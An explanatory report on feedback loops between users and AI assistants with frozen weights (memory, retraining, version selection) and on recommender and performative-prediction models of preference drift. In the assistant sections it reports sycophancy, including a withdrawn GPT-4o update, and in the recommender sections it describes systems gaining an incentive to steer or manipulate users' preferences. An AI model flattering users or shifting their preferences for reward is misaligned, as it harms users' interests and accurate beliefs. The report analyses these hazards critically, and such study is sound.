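# Feedback loops between users and AI assistants whose weights are frozen

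## How an assistant with frozen weights can still learn from its users

In a feedback loop between a person and a piece of software, the software's output affects what the person does next, which then affects the software's later output. Researchers have studied such loops mostly in recommender systems, the programs that choose which video, post or advertisement each visitor to a platform sees. A large recommender adjusts itself within minutes of a click. AI assistants such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude, which now have hundreds of millions of users, learn from them differently. An assistant's weights, the numbers that determine its answers, usually stay the same from one release to the next. Users' reactions can still affect later answers through notes that the software keeps about each user, the training of the next model, and the developer's choice of which model to release.

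### Weights, and when they change

In machine learning, a policy is the rule by which a system turns input into output. A recommender's policy takes in a user's history and picks the next video, while an assistant's policy takes in text and produces more text. The policy consists mostly of weights, also called parameters, which are large sets of numbers that a program combines with the input to calculate the output. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed* uses the unfinished sentence "Instead of turning left, she turned ___" to illustrate how training sets these numbers. Early in training, the model fills the gap more or less at random. Over millions of sentences, the training program adjusts the weights a little at a time until "right", "around" and "back" become likely continuations. An assistant writes its answers by the same kind of prediction, one token (a word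 or part of a word) at a time. Some randomness remains, so the same question can produce different answers on the same day, and a changed answer is weak evidence that the assistant has learned anything.

This stage, pre-training, produces a text predictor, which post-training turns into an assistant. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company first trains the model on good responses written by people or by existing models. It then uses reinforcement learning, in which the model produces responses to a prompt, a scoring procedure rates them, and the training program adjusts the weights to make the higher-rated responses more likely. The score is the reward signal. OpenAI combines several such signals, with different weightings, for correctness, helpfulness, safety and whether users like the answer. Developers often obtain a reward signal from a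 preference model, which they train on human judgements to predict which answers people will prefer.

An assistant's weights are frozen if they stay fixed while it serves users and change only when the developer releases a new version. In online learning, by contrast, the system updates its policy continually from responses as they arrive. *Learning on the Job* (Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem, 2026) lists the reasons developers of assistants rarely choose online learning: the cost of training infrastructure, the risk that new learning wipes out old skills, and the need to repeat safety tests after every update.

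A model with frozen weights can still give different answers when its input changes. That input is the context window, the text the model can take into account at one time. It holds the user's question, the earlier turns of the conversation, the developer's standing instructions (the system prompt) and anything else the surrounding software adds.

Tablan and his co-authors measured how much a model can gain in this way. They had Mistral Large, an open-weight model, attempt 97 banking tasks four times each. It had to serve a simulated customer and leave the bank's database in the correct state, and it could search about 700 policy documents. With no memory between attempts, its success rate stayed flat. When it was told after each attempt whether it had succeeded, wrote down one short rule, and could search its collected rules later, its success rate on a single try rose to 1.6 times the baseline.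 When it was also shown the correct sequence of actions after a failed attempt, the rate rose to 2.6 times the baseline. The rules also helped a different model, Claude Sonnet 5, so the gain came from the stored text. The researchers work for the company that built the memory system, and their test was favorable because the tasks repeated and the feedback was always correct. The results show that a frozen model can learn from feedback, but they are much weaker evidence about feedback from ordinary users, who seldom know whether an answer was right.

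### Four steps, and what carries the change

A loop between a user and a system has four steps. The system acts, the user responds, some part of the software records the response, and something in the system changes as a result. The loop closes only if something carries the effect from each step to the next.

*Monolith* (Liu, Zou and colleagues, 2022) describes all four steps for a recommender at ByteDance, the company behind TikTok. The first step happens through what appears on the screen, and the second through a click or a "like". To record the response, one queue collects users' actions and another collects the facts about the user and item that the model had when it made its recommendation. A program then matches the two using a key unique to each request. A purchase may come days after the advertisement, so the system keeps unmatched records on disk. The matched pairs go straight to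 the training machines, which adjust the weights and, every few minutes, copy the changed ones to the machines that serve users. Most of the weights are in very large tables with a row for each user and each item, so a click mainly changes the rows for the user who clicked and the item they clicked on.

Systems that train continually on streams of user feedback are still in use. *TAGR* (2026) describes one for live-stream advertising on Kuaishou, a Chinese video platform, that serves more than 400 million daily users. The reward can be as simple as viewing time, as in the *OneRec-V2 Technical Report* (2025), whose recommender scores a video by how long the user played it compared with other videos of similar length in that user's history.

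An assistant's loop also begins with an answer on the screen and a user's reaction to it, which may be a thumbs-up, a complaint, a rephrased question, or not coming back. The software doesn't always record that reaction. For example, a ChatGPT user can break the loop at this step by opening a Temporary Chat, which OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance* describes as a chat that creates no memories and isn't used for training. When the software does record the reaction, the fourth step can happen in three places.

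The nearest equivalent to learning is persistent memory, notes or profiles that the software stores outside the weights and adds to the context window of later chats. ChatGPT has had a form of it since April 2024. At first it mainly stored what users explicitly asked it to keep. Since April 2025, a background process has also condensed past conversations into notes. OpenAI's *Dreaming* announced a stronger version in 2026, with a summary page where users can correct the notes.

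Retraining changes the weights. In each round the developer collects data from a deployed model, trains on it and deploys the result. OpenAI may train on consumers' conversations unless they opt out, but does not train on business customers' conversations by default. It counted five major updates to its GPT-4o model in roughly the first year after the launch in May 2024, or one every two to three months. The interval can be much shorter. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues) reports that Cursor, which makes a programming tool, can turn users' reactions into a new version of its coding model in about five hours. Each version's weights are still frozen while it serves users.

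Finally, version selection is the developer's choice among candidate models. Developers commonly use an A/B test to help them choose, giving some users the candidate while others keep the current version, and comparing how the two groups behave. OpenAI runs such tests on a small number of users and looks at thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between answers shown side by side, and patterns of use. This loop needs no training on user data. If a developer made several candidates without consulting users and always released the one users liked best, users' tastes would still shape the assistant over time.

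| Loop | What changes | Whose responses | Delay | Who or what decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recommender with online learning | Weights, including a row for each user | Everyone's, though a user's row follows mostly that user's own | Minutes | The training program, towards a target that engineers set |
| Assistant: memory | Notes outside the weights | One user's | By a later chat | The software that writes the notes; the user can correct them |
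| Assistant: retraining rounds | Weights, for all users | Many users', pooled | Months for GPT-4o, about five hours at Cursor | The training program, on data and reward signals that the developer picks |
| Assistant: version selection | Which model or system prompt users receive | A test group's, in aggregate | Until the next release | The developer's staff |

Information can also pass from one route to another. According to OpenAI's *Memory and new controls for ChatGPT*, the company may also use memories to improve its models unless the user turns this off, so a note about one person may become training data for the model everyone uses.

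### One question, every Monday

Suppose a hospital cook asks ChatGPT every Monday about her plan to sell spice mixes by subscription. The first answer includes a warning that her margins look thin. She replies that she had hoped for more support and has already given notice at the hospital, then presses the thumbs-down button. The next Monday she opens a new chat and asks again.

Memory is the route most likely to matter by then. The context window may now contain a note that she is preparing to start a spice business and has given notice at her job, and perhaps another that she dislikes discouragement. The note about her job ought to improve the answer, since it shows that a mistake would now do her more harm. The note about discouragement could make the answer worse. OpenAI wants its memory system to follow users' standing instructions, such as "don't bring up Stan again", and a user could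 just as easily tell it not to bring up margins. Deleting the first chat would not necessarily help, because a saved memory can outlive the conversation it came from, as OpenAI's *Memory FAQ* points out.

Her thumbs-down also enters the second route. Rating the answer allows OpenAI to train on the entire conversation, even if she had opted out of training. Her rating will almost certainly not affect the answer she gets the following Monday, because a new version would have to come out within the week, and her rating would be one of a great many used to train it. Months later, the tendency that all those ratings share can affect the answers she gets. She may then get a gentler answer because of strangers' ratings, whether or not she ever rated one herself.

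Version selection may also change the answers she gets at any time. If she is in a test group, next Monday's answer comes from a different model, and her reaction helps decide which model everyone gets. Otherwise she receives each new release. ChatGPT's Instant model, the one for everyday questions, changed at least four times between late January and early May 2026. On 22 January OpenAI made GPT-5.2 Instant more conversational by rewriting its system prompt, without changing the weights, according to its *Model release notes*. It updated the same model's style on 10 February, then released GPT-5.3 Instant, which it presented as directly reflecting user feedback. GPT-5.5 Instant followed on 5 May, according to MacRumors' *ChatGPT Is Smarter, More Accurate, and Less Obsessed With Emojis After Upgrade* (2026). It would be hard to tell which differences between the cook's January and May answers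 came from her.

Each of these routes uses the cook's approval in place of a verdict on the business plan, which nobody has. The known hazard is sycophancy, which means agreeing with or flattering a user at the expense of accuracy or the user's interest. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update of GPT-4o because it was sycophantic. OpenAI counts validating doubts and urging impulsive actions as sycophancy, and acknowledges that user feedback can favour agreeable answers. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) found a related pattern in ratings of Claude. Conversations with moderate or severe potential to distort a user's beliefs, value judgements or actions received thumbs-up ratings at a higher rate than average. Only some users rate anything, so the pattern may not hold for the majority who don't. It is still directly relevant to retraining and version selection, because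 both use ratings as part of their data.

### A loop that also changes the user

The cook may change as well as the system. After a month of encouraging answers, she might stop asking whether the plan is sound and start asking how much to borrow. She would then get a different answer even from an assistant with no memory and the same weights, because the earlier answers changed what she believes and how she words her prompt.

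Dean, Dong and colleagues (2024), in *Accounting for AI and Users Shaping One Another*, put this into mathematical form. They treat the AI system and each user as two systems, each with an internal state, and the output of one is the input of the other. Their definition requires that the AI's output change the user's state; a model in which only the software adapts does not qualify. They illustrate it with a viewer whose attention span wears down over time and recovers when the videos are good:

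next attention = 0.5 × attention + video quality

watch time = video quality × attention

If quality stays at 1, attention and watch time both settle at 2. If quality falls to 0.5 and stays there, attention settles at 1 and watch time at 0.5. Halving quality therefore cuts watch time to a quarter. An engineer who assumed attention was fixed would have expected watch time only to halve, because that assumption leaves out the change in the viewer.

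*Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) distinguishes two ways a predictive system can perform well. It can fit people as they are (learning), or it can move them to where they are easier to fit (steering). Usage logs are rarely enough to tell the two apart. The cook may have asked about borrowing because the assistant encouraged her, or because a large order came in on Saturday. To show that the assistant changed her, a researcher would have to measure her views separately and compare her with similar people who received different answers.

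Mathematical work on recommenders that learn online from each user predicts that user and system push each other further in one direction, that similar users drift apart, that the policy settles once it fits the behaviour it causes, that a system rewarded for later outcomes benefits from changing people, and that drift is faster when updates are more frequent. These predictions assume a single policy that adapts quickly to each user. An assistant with frozen weights adapts to one person without changing those weights, while retraining or replacing the model affects all users at once. OpenAI acknowledged in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* that one default could not capture every preference among 500 million weekly users. Some of the theory may still apply; *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (2026), for instance, analyses repeated language-model training as a case of a model influencing its own data.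 It is an open question which of the predictions still hold when the feedback loop works through notes, pooled retraining and the choice of which model to release.

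## Recommenders that update on every response, and what their models predict

A model of the loop between a recommender and a user needs one rule for how the system learns from a response and another for how the user changes after seeing an item. Engineers can look up the first rule because it was programmed, but the second is a guess about psychology, and most of what the models predict depends on it. Three papers published between 2019 and 2022 each used a different guess.

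### Interest that moves with every click

Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues (2019), in *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems*, describe a user by one number for each item, the user's interest in it. Zero is indifference, a positive number is liking and a negative number is dislike. At each step the system shows a few items, and the user clicks on each with a probability that rises with interest: 27% at an interest of −1, 50% at 0 and 73% at 1. The response then changes the interest:

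after a click: new interest = interest + δ

after no click: new interest = interest − δ

Here δ (delta) is a small constant specific to the item. Suppose δ is 0.01 and the interest is 1. The user clicks 73% of the time, so the interest rises by about 0.005 per showing on average. If the interest is −1, it falls by the same amount. Each showing changes the interest very little, but after 5,000 showings it can be close to 50. Once it passes 5, the user clicks more than 99% of the time.

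Jiang and colleagues call a user's interest in an item degenerate when it ends up arbitrarily far from where it began. They prove that this happens for any item the system keeps showing forever, provided that each showing changes the interest by a limited amount and that, on average, high interests keep rising and low ones keep falling. The proof does not depend on the recommender's learning rule.

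The condition about averages matters most. In a simpler version of the model, without chance, it comes down to one number, k:

new interest = (1 + k) × interest + b

If k is above zero, the interest grows exponentially. If k lies between −2 and 0, the interest settles at −b/k. In the example by Dean, Dong and colleagues, the viewer whose attention wears down has k = −0.5 and b = 1, so their interest settles at 2. In this model, people who tire of what they see do not develop an extreme interest in it, however often the system shows it to them.

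The paper's simulation contains such cases, because Jiang and colleagues drew each item's δ at random between −0.01 and 0.01. When δ is negative, a click lowers the interest and a refusal raises it, so the interest keeps returning towards zero. Jiang and colleagues state that every item's interest goes to plus or minus infinity, but the averages show this only for items with a positive δ.

In the simulation, a system chose 5 of 100 items at each of 5,000 steps. Two versions learned from clicks. Thompson sampling draws a plausible click rate for each item from the evidence so far and shows the items with the highest draws. UCB (upper confidence bound) gives a bonus to items it has rarely shown, and shows every unseen item before repeating any. For comparison, an "Oracle" had access to the user's exact interests and showed the top five items, an "Optimal Oracle" showed the five items with the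 largest δ, and a fifth version chose at random. Interests moved fastest under the Optimal Oracle, followed by the Oracle, Thompson sampling, UCB and random choice. All but the random version soon narrowed to five items. Random choice also moved interests towards extremes, but much more slowly, so in this model learning speeds up a drift that exposure alone would cause.

Exploration, which means showing items of uncertain appeal to learn how users respond, usually slowed the drift. But adding a little random noise to the Oracle's ranking sped it up, because the noise led to recommendations of items in which users' interest grew quickly. Larger amounts of noise slowed the drift again.

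Adding new items limits drift more dependably. If the catalogue grows at a steady rate, the system can cap how many times it shows each item, which prevents any interest from drifting without limit. In simulations of 10,000 steps, UCB and random choice halted the drift even when the catalogue grew more slowly, while Thompson sampling needed steady growth. Neither Oracle halted it at any growth rate tested, because both kept recommending the same favourites.

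### A user who stays ahead of the estimate

Jiang and colleagues treat items as unrelated, so a click on one crime documentary carries no information about the user's interest in another. Kalimeris, Bhagat and colleagues (2021) object in *Preference Amplification in Recommender Systems* that real recommenders depend on inferences between related items. Their system uses matrix factorization, a common method that describes each user and each item by a short list of numbers. The system multiplies the matching numbers and adds the results to get a score. It converts the score into a predicted probability that the user will like the item, and shows higher-scoring items more often.

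In this model, the probability that a user likes an item is the system's predicted probability plus a drift. The drift is positive for positive scores and negative for negative ones. It is largest at a score of about 0.7 and fades beyond that, on the assumption that people with firm opinions rarely change them. At a score of 0.7, the system predicts that the user will like the item 67% of the time, but a moderately sensitive user (sensitivity 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1) likes it 83% of the time. After each response, the system adjusts its numbers for the user to close the gap. This raises the score and, with it, the user's preference, which opens a new gap.

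Kalimeris and colleagues prove that this process has only one resting point, where all the system's numbers for the user are zero and it predicts a 50% chance for everything. From any other start, the list of numbers grows in overall size at each expected update, as long as the items differ along every dimension the system uses. This holds for any learning rate, the setting that fixes how far one response moves the estimate. The proof does not give a rate of growth, and the drift soon becomes tiny. At a score of 3, the gap between prediction and preference is about 0.002 percentage points for the same user.

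A more serious weakness is that the model's user has no tastes apart from the system's estimate. If an engineer reset that estimate to zero, the modeled user would immediately become indifferent to everything. Real people would keep their preferences, and the system would have to relearn them. The model therefore describes how an estimate can follow a user whose tastes shift with it, but it cannot show how much lasting change a recommender causes in a person.

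The simulations started from film and song ratings and from artificial data. In both, the system came to predict that the user would almost certainly like some items and almost certainly dislike the rest. Kalimeris and colleagues also made a small share of the artificial items represent problematic content and gave the user an initial leaning towards it. The system showed this user more and more problematic content, even when it made up only 0.1% of the catalogue. Recommendations moved towards it through ordinary items that resembled it. A smaller learning rate slowed the narrowing, whether the rate shrank over time or was lower for the user's strongest tastes.

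### Preference as a direction

Dean and Morgenstern (2022), in *Preference Dynamics Under Personalized Recommendations*, give the user a state that exists independently of the recommender. They represent a user's preference as an arrow of length 1 and each item as another such arrow. The user's rating of an item is the cosine of the angle between the two, which is 1 when they point the same way, 0 at a right angle and −1 when they point in opposite directions. Seeing an item turns the user's arrow:

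new preference = preference + η × rating × item, rescaled to length 1

The step size η (eta) sets how strongly each rating moves the user's preference, towards the item if the rating is positive and away from it if the rating is negative. Psychologists call this pattern biased assimilation.

Suppose the system repeatedly shows one item to a user whose preference lies at 60 degrees to it, with η = 0.5. The user's arrow has a part along the item and a part at right angles to it. The update multiplies the first part by 1.5 and leaves the second unchanged, and rescaling does not affect their ratio, so each showing divides the tangent of the angle by 1.5. Over three showings, the tangent falls from 1.73 to 1.15, 0.77 and then 0.51, and the angle falls from 60 degrees to about 49, 38 and then 27. (Dean and Morgenstern's proof gives the same rate, although the formula in their first proposition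 omits a factor of 2 in the exponent.) The ratings climb from 0.50 to 0.65, 0.79 and then 0.89. An engineer who saw only the ratings might conclude that the recommendations were improving, although the system had shown the same item every time.

Two users who start on either side of a right angle are further apart after every showing:

| Showings | User who starts at 60° | User who starts at 89° | User who starts at 91° |
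|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60° | 89° | 91° |
| 3 | 27° | 87° | 93° |
| 10 | 2° | 45° | 135° |
| 20 | 0° | 1° | 179° |

The second and third users start 2 degrees apart, too little for any rating scale to detect. After ten showings they are at right angles, and after twenty they point in nearly opposite directions. If people become less impressionable with experience, they still diverge, but more slowly. When η falls as 1/(t + 1), with showings t counted from 0, ten showings divide the tangent by 11 instead of 58.

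Under these assumptions, a recommender needs to learn very little. It can keep showing any item within 90 degrees of the user's preference, and the preference will move toward that item. Dean and Morgenstern show that the total rating lost this way, compared with a perfect match at every step, stays below a fixed limit however long the process runs. To find such an item, the system can show one for a while and switch to a roughly opposite one if the ratings are bad.

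Dean and Morgenstern regard this as a reason to aim for something other than high ratings, and look for a policy that leaves preferences where they were. Repeating the closest item doesn't work, because the user still turns towards it. A random mixture can work, but only if the designer chooses proportions that balance around that user's preference. For example, if one item is 20 degrees to the left of the preference and another is 20 degrees to the right, showing each half the time makes their pulls cancel on average. The guarantee holds only if the user becomes less impressionable, the catalogue has suitable items on different sides, and the designer knows the user's original preference. Dean and Morgenstern give conditions under which ratings can reveal that preference, but leave the design of an estimator for noisy ratings to later work.

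### Five predictions, and what each one needs

According to the equations, the drift in these models is only partly a product of online learning, though researchers often attribute it to that. The table lists the five predictions and whether each depends on a policy that learns or on one that treats users separately.

| Prediction | Needs a policy that learns? | Needs a policy specific to each user? |
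|---|---|---|
| Amplification: a leaning and the served content push each other further | No, for the user's leaning; the content moves only if the policy responds to the user | Only for the content to follow that user |
| Divergence: similar users end far apart | No | No |
| Settling: the policy stops changing once it fits the behaviour it causes | Yes | No |
| Steering incentive: a system rewarded for later outcomes gains by changing users | Training, or someone choosing the policy by later outcomes | No |
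| Speed: more frequent updates and less exploration mean faster drift | Yes | Untested: each model follows one user |

In amplification, exposure strengthens the user's leaning, as it does for the user at 60 degrees, and the served content moves as well. The content can move this way only if the user's responses affect later recommendations. The systems in the other two papers meet this condition by learning. A fixed rule could meet it too if it took the user's history as input, for example "show the item closest to the last one this user liked".

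Users can diverge in at least three ways. A single item can push apart people who start on opposite sides of indifference, as in the table of angles. Chance can separate identical people. Under Jiang and colleagues' rule, two users with zero interest in the same item may reach opposite extremes because one happened to click the first few times. A learning system can also send similar users to different end points. Lankireddy, Nair and Manjunath (2025), in *Influence of Recommender Systems on Users*, studied a system that learns from ratings while each recommendation moves the user's preference part of the way towards the item shown. A setting controls how strongly the system favours items it already rates highly. In one example with three items, three users with different starting preferences ended at the same point when the setting was 7, and at different points when it was 8.

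Learning can also prevent divergence. The user who starts at 91 degrees turns against the item only because the recommender keeps showing it despite the user's dislike. A system that learned from the negative ratings would switch to another item. Dean and Morgenstern point out that personalization replaces two opposed camps with a more local effect they call mode collapse, in which people gather around whichever available item was nearest and the differences within each group disappear.

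The models differ on whether the system's estimate and the user's preference eventually settle. In Lankireddy and colleagues' model, the preference moves towards the items that the system shows, so it and the estimate both settle at the average of those items. In Kalimeris and colleagues' model, they never quite settle, because the preference always stays slightly ahead of the estimate. Jiang and colleagues' Oracle falls in between, since it soon shows the same five items every time while the user's interest in them keeps growing. Whether a model retrained in rounds on many people's data converges is a separate mathematical question.

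A recommender has an incentive to steer users only if its reward counts later responses. Under Jiang and colleagues' rule, a user with an interest of 1 in item A and 0.5 in item B at first clicks A 73% of the time and B 62%, so a system rewarded only for the next click shows A. If δ is 0.001 for A and 0.01 for B, and interest follows its average path, showing one item 500 times raises the click rate to 78% for A or 98% for B. The system collects about 380 clicks from A or 410 from B. A system rewarded for total clicks does better with B because B changes the user's interest more.

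Jiang and colleagues describe the Optimal Oracle as maximizing long-run engagement, but it ignores whether the user likes an item to begin with. In their simulation it drove some interests steeply down as well as up, and a user with very low interest in an item never clicks on it. A system that steered well would combine a large δ with a starting interest above zero.

Carroll, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2021) argue in *Estimating and Penalizing Preference Shift in Recommender Systems* that training for long-term results gives a recommender an incentive to manipulate users' preferences, and that short-sighted systems can also cause systematic, undesirable shifts. Dean and Morgenstern's repeated item illustrates the second point, since it shifts the user's preferences without any planning. The incentive also doesn't have to be deliberate, and Krueger, Maharaj and Leike have studied this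 possibility as "hidden incentives".

The prediction about speed has the weakest support. Jiang and colleagues varied how much information the system had and how much it explored, and Kalimeris and colleagues varied the size of each update. Neither varied how often the system updated, so the claim about frequency is an inference. The effect of exploration also depends on the measure. When Kalimeris and colleagues made their system favour high scores more strongly, it concentrated faster on a few items, but on the artificial data its estimate of the user grew more slowly. Lankireddy and colleagues simulated a user who changed a hundred times more slowly than the system and one who changed ten times faster. The paths looked different but appeared to end at the same place, so slower learning may delay a result without changing it. Slower learning does not protect against a recommender that repeats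 one item and never updates. In the example, such a recommender turned a user from 60 degrees to 27 in three showings.

### Evidence from real recommenders

None of the three papers estimated its central number (δ, the user's sensitivity, or η) from real people. Kalimeris and colleagues took their starting points from real ratings but applied an assumed drift. These rules are hard to test directly because, as Jiang and colleagues acknowledge, a user's interests are hidden and researchers need a good stand-in for them.

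The most direct support is evidence that behaviour narrows over time. Jiang and colleagues cite a 2014 analysis of MovieLens, a film-rating site, in which both the films recommended and the films people watched became less varied. This fits all three models, but as with other usage logs, the data cannot show whether people's tastes changed or the system got better at identifying them.

More recent tests weaken the idea that matrix factorization, the method Kalimeris and colleagues modelled, initially pushes people towards troubling material. *Datasets for Navigating Sensitive Topics in Recommendation Systems* (2025) compared the share of items with content warnings in each user's recommendations with the share in that user's history, using one collection of films and one of fan fiction. A matrix factorization method amplified such content least in both collections, and for films it recommended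 less of it than the users' histories contained. The most amplification came from a list of popular films in the film collection and from random choice in the fan fiction collection. The comparisons used recorded data, so no user responded to a recommendation and no loop could form, and the results bear only on the first step of amplification.

Studies of extreme content online raise a different problem, that people may not consume everything the system serves. *The Amplification Paradox in Recommender Systems* (Horta Ribeiro, Veselovsky and West, 2023) starts from two findings that seem to conflict. Automated accounts that follow recommendations reach increasingly partisan, conspiratorial or false material, but browsing records suggest that real people reach most of this material by other means, such as links on other websites. The paper's simulation gives users fixed tastes, lets them choose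 among the suggestions, and makes extreme topics appeal strongly to only a few. Under those conditions a recommender can reduce the attention that extreme content gets, even though an account that clicked on everything would be led towards it. In Dean and Morgenstern's example, by contrast, the user who starts at 91 degrees sits through twenty showings of an item they like less each time. Someone who could skip the item would see it less often, so their preferences would move less under the same rule.

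Evidence about how people react to repetition is also mixed. Dean and Morgenstern cite research in which users quickly grew bored with recommendations that were too alike. Such boredom would make k negative in Jiang and colleagues' simpler equation and stop the runaway. Lankireddy and colleagues cite findings that early experiences influence preferences most and that established preferences tend to stabilize, which favours an η that shrinks with time over a constant one. A person may well tire of a song within a week while growing more attached to a political view, and a single rule would then not fit both.

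Kalimeris and colleagues ran an experiment on Facebook's live recommender. They selected users for whom more than 25% of the videos seen over a week contained borderline nudity, which the platform allowed but some users might find objectionable. For three weeks, the system multiplied the scores of such videos by 0.1 for about 37,000 of these users and left the scores unchanged for a control group of the same size. As expected, the treated group saw progressively less of this content. Its likes, comments and other interactions rose by up to 2%. If these users had simply come to want what the system had been showing them, one would expect interactions to fall. The rise suggests that a recommender can show people more of something than they want because it misestimates their preferences, even if those preferences have not changed. The experiment did not measure preferences before and after,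 so it could not have detected the kind of drift the paper models.

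## What theory says when a model is retrained on data it has influenced

The recommender models describe one user and one estimate, while each round of retraining replaces the model that everyone uses. Performative prediction is the theory of learning when deploying a model changes the data it is later trained on or applied to. Its main results concern whether successive versions of the model stop changing, how many rounds of retraining that takes, and what the last version has learned.

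### Stable models and optimal models

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) set out the framework in *Performative Prediction*. It starts from a distribution map, a rule that assigns to each possible model the data people would produce while that model was in use. In one of their examples, a bank charges a high interest rate to applicants its model predicts will probably default, and the high rate makes default more likely. Ordinary machine learning assumes that the map assigns the same data to every model.

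Perdomo and colleagues call their idealized form of retraining repeated risk minimization:

next model = the model with the lowest average loss on the data that the current model produces

The loss measures a model's error, for instance as the squared difference between prediction and outcome. A model is performatively stable if retraining on the data it produces returns the same model. It is performatively optimal if no other model would have a lower loss, with each model's loss measured on the data that model would produce. A stable model is the best fit to the data it produces. To find an optimal model, a developer also has to account for how each candidate would change the data.

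A version of the paper's coin example, with numbers added, shows the difference between the two. Suppose a forecaster predicts how often a coin lands heads, and the chance of heads is 70% plus a fifth of the amount by which the forecast exceeds 50%. If the first forecast is 50%, the coin lands heads 70% of the time. Retraining on that result moves the forecast to 70%, which raises the chance of heads to 74%. The next forecast, 74%, raises it to 74.8%. Retraining settles at 75%, where forecast and outcome agree.

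The optimal forecast is 83%, but the coins then land heads only 77% of the time, so retraining once would change the forecast. Its average squared error is still lower than the stable forecast's (0.183 against 0.188), because exaggerating the chance of heads makes the coins more lopsided and therefore easier to predict. In Hardt and Mendler-Dünner's terms, the optimal forecaster steers the outcome as well as learning from it, whereas the stable one only learns.

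Repeated risk minimization takes each round's data as given, so it does not search for ways to influence people, although the deployed model may influence them anyway. A developer can search for the optimal model by releasing variants and comparing results. Lee and Zrnic (2026), in *Partially Performative Prediction*, analyse a method similar to an A/B test, which gives two slightly different models to two halves of a population and then shifts towards the one with the lower loss. A developer who only retrains may therefore have no incentive to steer people, but may acquire one if they start choosing among released versions according to how people behaved afterwards.

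### Why the sequence of models settles

The convergence theorem of Perdomo and colleagues uses three numbers. Sensitivity is the most that the data can move when the model moves by one unit. Smoothness is the most that the slope of the loss can change when the data or the model changes by one unit. Strong convexity is the least amount by which the loss curves upwards, so that a strongly convex loss has the shape of a bowl with no flat stretches. Retraining converges to a single stable model, from any starting point, if

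sensitivity < strong convexity / smoothness

Suppose two models are one unit apart and each is retrained on the data it influences. The two sets of data differ by at most the sensitivity, which Perdomo and colleagues measure by the earth mover's distance, the least average distance that probability has to travel to turn one distribution into the other. At any given point, the slopes of the two loss curves then differ by at most sensitivity × smoothness. When a loss curves sharply around its lowest point, a small change in slope moves that point only a little, by at most the change divided by the strong convexity. The new models are therefore closer together than the old ones if sensitivity × smoothness is less than the strong convexity. The same holds in every later round, and mathematicians call such an update a contraction. If each round halves the distance, ten rounds reduce any gap to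 about a thousandth of its original size.

Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining can fail if any one of the conditions is missing. In their example of a loss without curvature, the loss is the outcome times the prediction, predictions must lie between −1 and 1, and the outcome is a small positive multiple of the deployed prediction. If the deployed prediction is positive, so is the outcome, and the loss is lowest at a prediction of −1. Deploying −1 makes the outcome negative, and the loss is then lowest at 1. Retraining alternates between −1 and 1 forever, however weakly the outcome responds, because a loss without curvature is lowest at the edge of the range. Without smoothness, a tiny change in the data can abruptly change the slope of the loss, so its lowest point can jump even if the loss is strongly curved.

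If outcomes are too sensitive to predictions, retraining can fail in two ways. The predictions can grow without limit, as they do if the best fit to each round's data is 1 + 1.2 × the current prediction. If people react abruptly, there may also be no stable prediction for retraining to converge to. Suppose the outcome is 1 whenever the prediction is below one half and 0 otherwise. Predicting 0 then makes the outcome 1, predicting 1 makes it 0, and no prediction matches the outcome it causes. The optimal prediction is one half, which is off by one half, while every other prediction is off by more.

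These are worst cases, so a system that violates the condition may still settle. The theorem also doesn't establish how good the stable model is for anyone. Perdomo and colleagues do show that, under strong convexity and a limit on how steeply the loss varies with the data, the distance between any stable model and any optimal one has an upper bound proportional to the sensitivity. The two are therefore nearly the same when people barely react to the model.

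### Populations that respond slowly, and worlds that drift

This framework assumes that people respond fully to the current model and that earlier models have no effect. Brown, Hod and Kalemaj (2020), in *Performative Prediction in a Stateful World*, replace the distribution map with a transition map, under which the next data depend on both the deployed model and the current data. In one of their examples, geometric decay, a fixed fraction of the population responds to the newest model each round and the rest do not change. In another, several groups respond to models of different ages because some hear about changes later than others.

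A population with a state of its own is harder to settle. In their counterexample, the population is a single number, the model predicts that number, and the loss is the squared error:

next population = 1 + s × current population + s × current model

Here s is the population's sensitivity both to the model and to its own past. Since each new model matches the current population, the two effects add up, and the next value is 1 + 2s × the current one. At s = 0.4 the sequence settles at 5. At s = 0.6 it grows forever, although 0.6 is within the limit for populations that don't depend on their own past, which for squared error is any sensitivity below 1. Brown and colleagues' general condition is that sensitivity × (1 + smoothness / strong convexity) be below 1.

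They also simulated loan applicants who adjust their credit records to suit a lender's model. One group reacted at once, another a round late and a third two rounds late. Over the first ten rounds, the quickest group received 2.4% more favourable predictions than the slowest. The lender's model became accurate long before it stopped changing, except when applicants could manipulate their records most easily. A developer who watched only accuracy could conclude that the loop had finished while the model and the applicants were still adjusting to each other.

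Brown and colleagues acknowledge that an institution has no clear way to verify that a fixed transition map exists, let alone measure its sensitivity. More recently, Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, assume less about the population and let the data depend in any way on the entire history of deployed models. They look for a stable sequence of models, in which no single fixed model would have had a lower loss on the data that the sequence produced. This is a weaker condition than settling on one stable model, since the deployed models may keep changing.

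The world also changes for reasons unrelated to the model. Lee and Zrnic describe each round's data as a mixture of people's response to the model and an outside component that the model doesn't affect. The outside component makes the loop easier to stabilize. If it supplies at least half of the data in every round, the theorem holds with twice as much sensitivity as before. But it can also move the stable point from one round to the next. Lee and Zrnic therefore add up how much worse each deployed model does than that round's stable model, and show that the total grows with how far the stable point moves.

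In their simulation, based on credit records of 30,000 people, some applicants adapted to the model and others did not. When those who did not adapt stayed the same from round to round, a larger share of them brought the models closer to stability. When that group changed at random each round, a larger share made the models worse, because each version was fitted to a population that had since changed. Data the model has not influenced therefore stabilize retraining only to the extent that those data are stable.

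### A stable signal and a feedback strength

Except for the result of Farina and Perdomo, these guarantees require the model's influence to be limited, whereas a large platform or assistant may have a great deal of influence. In *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, Moritz Hardt drops that requirement by assuming more about what people respond to. His example is a platform that predicts how long visitors will watch each video. Average watch time has two parts. One is the stable signal, which does not depend on the model and which Hardt identifies with the quality of the video. The other comes from the platform's own prediction, because the platform displays videos with high predictions more prominently:

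average watch time = stable signal + feedback strength × current prediction

Developers often add a penalty for large predictions to the training loss. For a single video, training then looks for the prediction that minimizes

(prediction − watch time)² + penalty × prediction²

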